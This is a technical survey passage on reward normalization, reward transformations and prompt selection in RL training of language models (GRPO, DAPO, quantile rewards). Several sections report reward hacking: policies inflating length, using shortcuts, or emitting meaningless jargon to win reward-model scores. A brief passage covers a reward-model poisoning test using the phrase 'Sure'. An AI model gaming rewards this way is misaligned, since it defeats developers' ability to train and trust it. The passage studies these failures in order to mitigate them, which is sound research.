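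Wang and colleagues prove a matching lower limit on the error of the normalized gradient estimate. The limit is proportional to the noise variance divided by the total reward variance (the third row of the table), so it is 87 times as high for the narrow prompt. They describe it as growing in proportion to one over the variance as variance falls, but the fraction can't exceed 1 because the total variance includes the noise. In the worst case, all the reward variance on a prompt is noise, and the policy learns from it at full strength.

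A larger $\varepsilon$ is a compromise. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, noise makes up about 14% of the combined squared advantage in this example, and the narrow prompt still counts for more than it would without division. For right-or-wrong rewards, Davis and Recht show that raising $\varepsilon$ moves the objective from the arcsine back toward $p$.

### Evidence from right-or-wrong rewards

Ge and colleagues defend normalization with an argument based on step size rather than noise. If a function's gradient can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a standard choice of step size is $1/L$. For a linear softmax policy and prompts with exactly one correct answer, they prove that $L$ is at most $4X^2p(1-p)$, where $X$ is the largest norm of any prompt's feature matrix. On a prompt with low reward variance, the gradient is small but also changes slowly, so training can safely take a larger step.

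This alone would suggest dividing by the variance, but the curvature can increase during the step. Within a distance of $\mathrm{STD}/X$ from the current weights, the curvature is at most $\tfrac52X^2\,\mathrm{STD}$, and a step divided by the standard deviation stays inside that region. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the paper's convergence bound by 2.5 times the average standard deviation, which improves the bound if the average is below 0.4, the standard deviation at a success rate of 20% or 80%. The proof assumes exact gradients and that different prompts have features at right angles. In the paper's measurements, gradients from different prompts were nearly at right angles at first but became more coupled during training.

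They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with eight samples per prompt and AdamW. They compared three methods, all of which subtracted the group's mean reward. The first then divided by each prompt's standard deviation, the second divided by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, and the third didn't divide. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

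| Division | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per prompt | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Whole batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The methods performed about equally for the first 100 iterations, when many groups had all correct or all incorrect answers and the rest had similar success rates. Between iterations 100 and 300, success rates became more varied, and per-prompt division pulled ahead of no division by about 3 points on the easy set and 7 on the hard set. After that the lead stopped growing, and on the hard set it shrank to 2.9 points by iteration 500, so much of the benefit there seems to have been faster learning.

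All methods used the learning rate that worked best without division, so poor tuning of the baseline doesn't explain the result. Still, a lead of 7 points is surprisingly large for a method that can favor one prompt over another by at most 1.5 to 1. Favoring some prompts doesn't explain all of the lead, since dividing by a single factor for the whole batch also helped. That factor changes over time, so AdamW doesn't fully cancel it, and it can act like a learning-rate schedule.

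The advantage was less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter model. On a training set where the model could already solve 68% of the problems, final accuracy was 85.9% with per-prompt division, 85.4% with batch division and 86.1% with no division. These differences are within the variation between runs. On a harder training set, per-prompt division finished about 6 points ahead of no division on a separate competition benchmark, but in only one run. Ge and colleagues conclude that normalization helps when the prompts that still provide a signal differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues saw little effect either way when mathematics answers were rewarded simply as right or wrong.

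Wang and colleagues' agent experiments suggest that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helps, despite their own result on noise. GRPO, which does this division, reached an average peak success rate of 67.5% over four tasks, while Dr. GRPO, which omits it, reached 55.8%. The whole difference comes from FrozenLake, a navigation game that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. GRPO reached 70.9% there and Dr. GRPO 23.2%, but the two were within a point of each other on each of the other three tasks. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss averages over tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

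### Evidence from dense rewards

The clearest gains from removing the division come from training with a learned reward model that gives continuous scores. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight answers per prompt. Removing the division from GRPO raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 61.1% to 68.1% on ArenaHard's creative writing prompts. It also made the answers slightly more varied.

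They repeated the comparison with two rewards that multiply quality by a measure of diversity. With a measure based on wording, removing the division raised the two win rates by 5.3 and 6.6 points. With a measure based on meaning, the first win rate rose by 3.5 points and the second fell by 0.9, which is within its margin of error. The average number of distinct answers rose from 3.35 to 5.49.

The results fit the noise explanation. So does the lack of an effect on mathematics, where rewards contain little noise and the factor can vary only slightly. But the team trained one model per setting and didn't measure the reward model's noise. Their objective also includes a KL penalty, so removing the division may have changed the balance between the reward and that penalty. A different KL coefficient might have produced some of the same gain.

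### Several rewards at once

When training adds up several rewards, the division can also give different sets of totals the same advantages. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (they calculate the standard deviation with $n-1$ in the denominator). Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better answer now satisfies both criteria instead of one.

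The paper's method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately, adds the results and then normalizes the sums over the whole batch. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of ±1.41, twice those for totals of 0 and 1. But separate normalization can't break every tie between totals. The paper predicts nonzero advantages for three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. In fact, the two sets of normalized rewards are opposites, so they cancel.

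Dropping the division also distinguishes a total reward of 2 from a total of 1, but it failed when Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. They used a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
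| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The policy trained without normalization learned correctness about as well as the others but never learned the format, plausibly because differences in correctness can be six times as large as differences in format. When all answers to a prompt are equally correct, their rewards differ only because of format. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which scales this small difference up to the size a difference in correctness would have. Without the division, the format difference produces a small update compared with those from other prompts. A format check makes few mistakes, so normalization here mostly amplified a useful signal.

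Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, can also reduce accuracy. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with one reward for accuracy and another for staying within a length limit. Average accuracy fell from 25.8% before training to 13.4% with GDPO, while ordinary GRPO on the summed rewards raised it to 39.0%. On tool use with two other models, GDPO was a little under 2 points more accurate than summing.

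GDPO's failure must involve its final step over the batch, either alone or in interaction with the rest of the method. A version that normalized the rewards separately but skipped that step scored 38.8%, almost the same as summing them. About 90% of the untrained model's answers already met the length limit, so separate normalization would magnify the effect of the few that didn't, but the 38.8% score shows that this doesn't explain the failure by itself. However, Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the batch step sometimes made training fail.

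Jiang and colleagues propose weighting each normalized reward by its own standard deviation, which restores the original proportions between the rewards. Their advantage is the weighted sum of the rewards minus its mean, divided by the weighted sum of the rewards' standard deviations. GRPO divides the same quantity by the standard deviation of that weighted sum, which is smaller unless the rewards rise and fall together. The new method therefore differs from GRPO only in giving less weight to prompts on which the rewards conflict. It reached 42.2% accuracy on the mathematics task and kept 99.9% of answers within the limit.

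### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In most of these comparisons, removing or changing the division alters the weight of each prompt, the amount of noise, the effective learning rate and the strength of any KL penalty all at once. A decisive experiment would vary the true spread and the noise independently. It could start from a known ground truth reward, shrink the differences between answers by various amounts on a random half of the prompts, and add errors of a known size. Some errors should be independent across answers, and others should favor a feature the policy can learn.

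The researchers would then train the same initial policy on each version of the reward using four methods: no division, division by one factor for all prompts, full group normalization, and normalization with a larger $\varepsilon$. They would need to tune the learning rate and KL coefficient separately for each method, run several seeds, and compare the policies' ground truth rewards at equal KL divergence and at equal training time.

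If low variance is only a matter of units, multiplying all rewards by one well-chosen factor should work as well as any other method, even when the rewards on half of the prompts have been shrunk. If the problem is that reward scale differs between prompts, group normalization, which divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, should restore the lost training speed as long as the errors in the rewards are small. Once those errors exceed the true reward differences on the shrunken prompts, normalization should start to do worse than leaving the rewards undivided, and this should happen sooner if the errors favor a feature the policy can learn.

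## What order-preserving transformations do to learning

Multiplying rewards by a positive constant scales every gap between scores by the same factor. Other increasing functions can stretch some gaps and shrink others. Neither changes the order of any two answers, so ranking accuracy stays the same, but the reward variance, the speed of learning and the best policy under a KL penalty can change.

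### Slopes and constants

Suppose training uses $f(r)$ in place of $r$, where $f$ is a smooth increasing function. If a policy's answers to a prompt all score close to their average $\bar r$, then $f$ is nearly a straight line over that range, and

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\;\approx\;f'(\bar r)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[r]$$

The transformation $f$ then acts like multiplication by its slope near the prompt's scores, so the learning signal is stronger where the curve is steep and weaker where it is flat. Under a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$, if two answers with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ start out equally likely, the optimal policy makes the first $\exp\big((f(r_1)-f(r_2))/\lambda\big)$ times as likely as the second. Widening the gap between their rewards therefore also makes the optimal policy favor the higher-scoring answer more strongly.

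Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes nothing, even if each prompt has its own constant, because the constant cancels in the advantage and, through the normalizing constant $Z(x)$, in the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives every state a number called a potential and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step. Over a language model's whole answer, these changes add up to the final potential minus the prompt's potential. The final potential is usually set to zero, so the shaping adds only a constant for each prompt and has no effect if the algorithm gives one reward for the whole answer.

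Adding a per-prompt constant does matter when a curved function is then applied to the scores, because the constant determines which part of the curve they fall on. Bradley-Terry training leaves this constant undetermined, so several of the transformations below first subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

### One concave and one convex transformation

Suppose a tabular policy gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a fair one 40% and an excellent one 10%, with ground truth rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The table compares training on these rewards, their square roots and their squares. The square root is concave (it flattens as the reward rises), so it moves the fair answer's score toward the excellent one's. The square is convex and moves it toward the poor one's. The time comes from solving the training equations numerically without a KL penalty, and the optima use $\lambda=0.2$.

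| | Square root | Unchanged | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0.71, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.25, 1 |
| Initial reward variance | 0.153 | 0.110 | 0.085 |
| Initial rate of gain in ground truth reward | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Time to reach a ground truth reward of 0.9 | 43 | 24 | 18 |
| Excellent answer's probability at the optimum | 51% | 73% | 89% |
| KL divergence at the optimum | 0.85 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
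| Ground truth reward at the optimum | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Training with the square root starts almost twice as fast as with the square, because the square root widens the gap between the two most common answers. By time 7, all three versions have reached a ground truth reward of about 0.49, but the square root has raised the fair answer to 70% and the excellent one to only 14%, while the square has raised them to 44% and 27%. The policy trained on square roots then has to lower the probability of the fair answer again. Shang and colleagues describe this pull toward a mediocre answer. Squaring weakens it without misordering any answers, but like their beneficial error, squaring helps only if the policy gives the excellent answer reasonably often.

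Squaring the reward gives a better optimum partly because it lets the policy move further from its starting point. When the training reward is the ground truth, no transformation can beat the original reward at equal KL divergence, because the KL-regularized optimum is the policy with the highest expected reward at its distance from the start. At equal KL divergence, a transformation can help only if training stops before the optimum or the scores are unreliable.

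Unreliable high scores reverse the ranking of the three versions. If the top-scoring answer is an exploit with a ground truth reward of 0, the policy's ground truth reward starts at 0.20. At the optimum, it is 0.24 with square roots, 0.12 with unchanged rewards and 0.04 with squares.

### The log-sigmoid around a reference answer

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a concave transformation from a definition of success. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt. The goal is a policy that samples from the initial policy's answers, reweighted by the probability of being good, raised to the power $1/\lambda$. The KL-regularized optimum reweights by $\exp(f(r)/\lambda)$, so the two match when $f(r)$ is the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley-Terry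 model, this gives

$$f(r)=\log\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The transformation $\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ has slope $1-\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Three points below the reference, the slope is 0.95, so differences between rewards are almost unchanged. Three points above, it is 0.047, which cuts the reward variance of tightly grouped answers about 450-fold. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the policy still does badly.

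The effect on the optimum is even larger. Suppose two answers beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. At $\lambda=1$, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. At $\lambda=0.1$, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish two such answers.

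The logarithm also changes the result of adding several rewards. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 probability of beating the references on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the transformed sum favors the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8 at $\lambda=1$, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities of being good in each respect.

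Wang and colleagues tested the method with PPO on separate helpfulness and harmlessness tasks. For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it came from stock refusals. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence, according to two judge models not used in training. Policies trained on the raw reward also relied more on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts for a per-prompt constant. The log-sigmoid without the subtraction did worse than the raw reward.

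### Sigmoids and clipping against reward hacking

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and average over $M$ reference answers sampled from the initial policy:

$$f(r)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(m)}\big)$$

The result is the reward model's estimate of how often the answer would beat a reference. It lies between 0 and 1 and is steepest near the reference scores, where the policy's scores start. Unlike the log-sigmoid, it is also flat far below them, so a policy whose answers all scored that low would get little signal.

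Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback, using a reward model that ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. The table gives the length-controlled win rate against the initial policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, the score out of 10 on MT-Bench (a test of two-turn conversations) and the average answer length on AlpacaEval. Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards.

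| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy, no training | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Unchanged, $r$ | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardized, $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to $[\mu-s,\ \mu+s]$ | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid around a reference | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Min-max, $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
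| Sigmoid around references | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

The unchanged reward produced extreme reward hacking. One policy answered a request for presentation slides with a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms.

Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should have an upper limit and should rise quickly before leveling off. A fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce hacking, but clipping failed completely, even though it also limits the reward at any one moment. This is probably because the clipping window moves up with the running mean, so the policy can always get more reward by pushing scores higher.

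The success of min-max scaling also complicates the conclusion, because this scaling is linear. It subtracts one number from the reward and divides by another, which mostly strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. With the experiment's KL coefficient of 0.005, the penalty at a KL divergence of 100 is 0.5. That is half of the min-max range, but it is small compared with a gain of several points on the raw scale. In a separate test with the raw reward, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced hacking. Much of the protection in the table may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty, and a fair comparison would tune the coefficient for each method.

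Fu and colleagues also credit the sigmoid with making PPO's critic more stable. The critic predicts returns across all prompts, which is easier when those returns vary less. This variation is separate from reward variance. Their theorem bounds the variance of returns by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is PPO's discount factor. At their setting of 0.999 the bound is a million, so the measured critic losses are much better evidence than the theorem.

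The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. On a dialogue dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw reward and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base finished at 0.84 with the raw reward and 0.81 with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for their explanation about the critic, but group normalization could also explain it. Suppose four answers score 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 points above a reference. The sigmoid cuts their standard deviation from 0.56 to 0.002, which by itself should almost stop training on that prompt. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which undoes most of the sigmoid's flattening and gives advantages of −1.5, −0.2, 0.6 and 1.1, compared with −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3 for the raw scores.

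### The quantile under the initial policy

A more radical transformation discards the reward model's gaps altogether. It replaces an answer's score with its quantile, the share of the initial policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher:

$$q(x,y)=P_{y'\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big)=F_x\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

Here $F_x$ is the cumulative distribution function of the scores. If the scores are continuous, then for answers from the initial policy

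$$P(q\le u)=P\big(r\le F_x^{-1}(u)\big)=F_x\big(F_x^{-1}(u)\big)=u$$

The quantile is therefore uniform on $[0,1]$. Its mean is $\tfrac12$ and its variance is $\int_0^1u^2\,du-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$, or about 0.083. Every prompt starts with this variance, whatever the reward model and the initial policy.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the reward leaves each answer's quantile unchanged. Two reward models that rank answers identically therefore become identical teachers once their rewards are converted to quantiles. This includes the perfectly accurate reward model that Razin and colleagues construct, whose tiny reward gaps otherwise make training arbitrarily slow. For continuous scores, using quantiles comes close to making the accuracy view true, because only the ranking still affects training. The averaged sigmoid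 is a softer version of the quantile. If the reward scale is very large, each sigmoid becomes a step from 0 to 1, and their average becomes the share of references that the answer beats.

Right-or-wrong rewards are not continuous, so the guarantee fails for them. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, right answers score exactly 0.5 more than wrong ones and the variance is $p(1-p)/4$, so the transformation only halves the original gap between them. The definition above counts a tie as a full win, which makes the gap only $p$. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0.99.

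The quantile also compresses differences between rare high scores. For normally distributed rewards, rising from the average to one standard deviation above it increases the quantile by 0.34, while rising from two to three standard deviations above the average increases it by 0.02. This limits the damage if extreme scores are errors, but weakens the training signal for favoring an outstanding answer over a very good one.

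### Equal signals on unequal prompts

Because the quantile has the same distribution on every prompt, the quantiles of the KL-regularized optimum's answers do too. At $\lambda=0.1$, these answers have an average quantile of 0.90, and the optimal policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is 1.3 on every prompt. A developer can therefore choose $\lambda$ once, without considering the reward model's scale, and prompts whose scores are close together still contribute to training.

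Ranking causes problems on prompts where all answers are about equally good. The reward model's scores still differ slightly, and ranking spreads those differences over the whole range from 0 to 1. The policy then moves just as far as on a prompt with real differences, but only in response to the reward model's errors. In the earlier example of a narrow prompt, noise would make up about 87% of the quantile's variance if the true values and the noise were normally distributed, almost the same share as under group normalization. Merging answers of similar quality before ranking them, as Viswanathan and colleagues do, would address this directly, but the scores would no longer be uniform.

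The quantile differs from group normalization later in training because it is always computed relative to the initial policy. As the policy improves, its answers' quantiles approach 1, and at the optimum for $\lambda=0.1$ their variance is only 0.01, whereas group normalization would keep restoring the spread.

In practice, the algorithm estimates quantiles from $K$ sampled answers per prompt. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate is within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2K}$ of the true quantile. With 100 samples, this bound is 0.14 at 95% confidence. Answers that beat all the samples all get an estimate of 1, so the policy can't learn from differences among them.

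### Experiments with quantile rewards

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S with PPO, using 100 samples per prompt. Sampling took about 29% of the total training time. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the quantile reward gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than the raw reward and three other methods. On summarization, it matched the best of them.

They then applied a second transformation to suit how people would use the policy. If a system will return the best of four answers, high quantiles matter most, so they used the convex function $e^{10q}$. This raised the best-of-4 win rate over the best competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization. If an attacker will pick the worst of several answers, low quantiles matter most, and the concave function $-e^{-10q}$ improved the corresponding win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%.

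Balashankar and colleagues also report that quantile rewards resist hacking. They added a stock phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred answers in the reward model's training data, then tested the model on pairs where the rejected answer contained the phrase. The quantile-calibrated model was more accurate than the ordinary one. But an exact quantile transformation can't change the order of two answers to the same prompt, so the improvement must come from another difference between the two models.

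Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the quantile for a different reason. Its known distribution gives the normalizing constant of the optimal policy exactly:

$$Z=\int_0^1e^{u/\lambda}\,du=\lambda\,\big(e^{1/\lambda}-1\big)$$

For normally distributed raw rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, they calculate that estimating $Z(x)$ well would take about $10^{40}$ samples per prompt. With $Z$ known, their method can skip the policy gradient and fit each answer's probability directly to its value under the optimal policy. At $\lambda=0.1$, the target is to raise the probability of only the top 23% of the initial policy's answers.

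On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached length-controlled win rates of 50.6% and 49.8% on two datasets. REBEL, a method that fits differences between raw rewards, reached 46.3% and 39.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the transformation, since REBEL also learns from pairs of answers instead of single ones. The results are also weak evidence about the benefit of a uniform reward, because the best models used only one reference score per prompt on the first dataset and three on the second. With one reference score, the estimated quantile is 1 if the answer scores at least as high as the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

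### What is known about speed

None of these studies isolates the effect of a transformation on learning speed. Wang and colleagues trained every policy for 20,000 steps, enough for all of them to converge. Balashankar and colleagues compared policies by KL divergence, which doesn't show how many steps each needed. Fu and colleagues compared final policies after most of the methods had led to reward hacking, and they acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the win rate of the best checkpoint.

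Their closest evidence on speed comes from a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right. Its slope at the starting point is 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid, and the policy trained with it had lower early win rates, which fits the theory. But the shifted curve also changes which answers earn most of the reward, and the policy later began to hack it.

Matrenok and colleagues prove that if $f$ is strictly increasing with a finite value at the top quantile, its exact shape hardly affects the optimal policy when $\lambda$ is small enough. Yet in their preliminary tests, training on $\log q$ gave slightly worse results than training on $q$. They suspect that transformations change how training proceeds, but leave the question to future work. Shang and colleagues' comparison of partial credit with all-or-nothing reward comes closer to the practical question, because all-or-nothing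 reward is an extreme convex version of partial credit. But all-or-nothing reward turns different scores into ties, so it doesn't preserve the full ranking.

Researchers could measure speed separately from hacking by training on the ground truth reward and on several strictly increasing functions of it, since none of these could reward a worse answer more than a better one. They would need to give all versions the same average reward standard deviation at the start, tune the learning rate for each, and either drop the KL penalty or adjust it so that the optimal policies are equally far from the initial one. The main result would be the number of steps each version takes to reach several levels of ground truth reward, because the example with square roots and squares shows that which version is ahead can change during training. Running the test with and without group normalization, and with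 initial policies that produce excellent answers often or rarely, would show when a convex function's later gains make up for its slower start.

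## Whether to change the starting policy or the prompts instead

Reward variance, as Razin and colleagues define it, depends on the policy and the prompt as well as the reward model. So instead of rescaling or transforming the reward, a developer can start from a policy whose answers differ more in quality, or train on prompts where the current policy's answers already do.

### A short supervised phase first

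In 2023, Razin and colleagues tested changing the starting policy on the three datasets where flat rewards were most common. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning ended with a mean training reward of 0.101 when applied directly to the pretrained model, and 0.537 when the model was first finetuned with supervision.

They also tried three fixes that need fewer resources, with three settings of each. The best result was 0.053 with a higher learning rate, 0.077 with a higher sampling temperature (which flattens the token probabilities) and 0.080 with an entropy bonus, so none matched the default. A higher temperature and an entropy bonus make answers more varied, but the extra variety rarely includes a better answer.

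Most of the 0.537 came from the supervised phase, since supervised finetuning alone reached 0.493 in the main comparison. After a short supervised phase with only 1% of the labeled inputs and 40% of the optimization steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase. The short phase also left far fewer prompts with almost no reward spread.

A small amount of supervised finetuning can work because the policy only has to start producing good answers occasionally. If finetuning raises the success rate on a prompt from 0.1% to 5%, the policy still fails 95% of the time, but the reward variance grows almost fifty-fold.

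Most newer studies find that a supervised phase helps early in training, but their findings differ on whether it improves the final result. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning hardly converged without this phase, because the pretrained model followed the task so poorly that nearly all its answers scored low. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that search the web over many steps, found that about half of the papers skip the supervised phase. The rest report steadier and faster training with it, and one of those also reports a much higher final score.

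Other results suggest that the supervised phase matters less. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports about the same final accuracy with and without it, although direct reinforcement learning sometimes collapsed into garbled output, which never happened after the supervised phase. In *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), the benefit was largest at the start and then faded. The results most likely disagree because the starting policies differed. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, calls the phase essential when the model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough good answers by itself. Many recent pretrained models can already produce enough good answers without it.

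Supervised finetuning can also remove variety that reinforcement learning needs. *PriFT* (2026) compares several finetuning methods. One of them, which reweights the training examples as the model learns, produced a better starting policy than the standard method, but that policy improved less during reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the method concentrating probability on fewer lines of reasoning.

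A better starting policy also can't fix a reward model that scores common answers too close together. In the earlier summary example, suppose supervised finetuning eliminates the gibberish and leaves the two summaries equally likely. Reward variance stays at about 0.20 under the wide-gap model but falls from 0.020 to 0.0025 under the narrow-gap model, because most of the narrow-gap model's variance came from the gibberish.

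### How often a group carries no signal

The second option is to choose prompts. Most research on this uses right-or-wrong rewards, for which the chance of a wasted group is easy to calculate. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, then $G$ independent answers are all correct with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both cases make every advantage zero, so the group contributes no reward gradient with probability

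$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |

The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 99% wastes as many groups as one of 1%.

Researchers call such cases zero-variance prompts. The name is slightly misleading because the zero variance is in the sampled group. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the true reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which is positive unless the policy always succeeds or always fails. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which 512 answers from a small model were all right or all wrong. Training on these problems produced advantages near zero, so the KL penalty dominated the updates. Even with 512 samples,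 though, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts would yield only failures 60% of the time.

Wasted groups are common and take a lot of time to generate. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that they made up 30% to 99% of each batch in two training runs, and that generating answers took about half of each step's time. They are most frequent early in training, when the policy fails on nearly every prompt, and near the end, when it has solved most of them.

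### Dynamic sampling

The best-known response is dynamic sampling. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as part of a modified version of GRPO. The algorithm samples a group of answers for each prompt, discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full.

A group whose advantages are all zero adds nothing to the gradient sum, so discarding it helps only if another group replaces it. Without replacements, fewer prompts contribute to each batch as training proceeds, and the gradient estimate becomes smaller and noisier.

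Yu and colleagues started from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B, without a supervised phase, and trained it with 512 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain. It might have a different effect without the other changes.

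If a share $z$ of groups has no signal, filling a batch takes on average $1/(1-z)$ times as many groups. That is 1.4 times as many when $z$ is 30%, but 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating 3 to 9 times as many answers per batch. It reduces the waste by saving usable groups that didn't fit into one batch and training on them in the next.

Yu and colleagues argue that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because when a system waits for the longest answer before each update, additional shorter answers add little time. Their run also needed fewer steps. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step and led to lower accuracy after about step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only the bad ones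 for comparison. However, the original rule keeps or discards all of a prompt's answers together, so this can't explain the result if the experiment followed that rule.

### Trying a few answers before committing

Dynamic sampling pays for a full group before finding out whether it is useful. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, propose a cheaper test called Pilot-Commit. In the version with 64 answers per prompt, each training step works as follows:

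1. The policy writes 16 pilot answers to each of 384 prompts.
2. The algorithm keeps prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%. It postpones harder prompts to a later pass through the data, skips easier ones, and permanently removes those with 16 correct answers.
3. The policy writes 48 more answers to each of 128 surviving prompts and trains on all 64.

The limits are asymmetric because success rates usually rise during training, so a prompt at 15% is moving toward the point of highest variance, while one at 85% has already passed it. To save time, the system generates the pilot answers for one step together with the remaining answers for another, which means some answers come from a policy up to four steps old.

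Kim and colleagues compared Pilot-Commit with GRPO and DAPO on mathematics, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With 64 or 128 answers per prompt, Pilot-Commit reached the target accuracy with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer answers than GRPO. Compared with DAPO, it needed 2.3 to 4.0 times fewer in three settings, and in the fourth DAPO never reached the target. With 16 answers per prompt, the pilot uses half the group, and the reduction relative to GRPO ranged from none to 1.4-fold.

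The paper gives the number of answers and the time per step for the 14-billion-parameter model, which is enough to estimate how long training takes to reach 57% average accuracy.

| Method | Answers per step | Seconds per step | Answers to target | Hours to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,192 | 248 | 4.10 million | 34 |
| Pilot-Commit | 12,288 | 299 | 2.15 million | 15 |
| DAPO | 24,576 | 453 | 4.92 million | 25 |

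DAPO generated the most answers but finished sooner than GRPO, because it needed about 200 steps instead of 500. This supports Yu and colleagues' argument about time, at least on a system with 64 GPUs generating answers in parallel. On a smaller system, generation would take up more of each step's time and DAPO would look worse.

Other methods predict which prompts will be useful before sampling anything. According to Gholipour's (2026) survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, GRESO uses each prompt's past rewards, which take no extra work to collect. *LEEPS* (2026) also uses the history of similar prompts, which takes about two seconds per step. Kim and colleagues object that such records go out of date as the policy changes.

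### Keeping only the high-variance prompts

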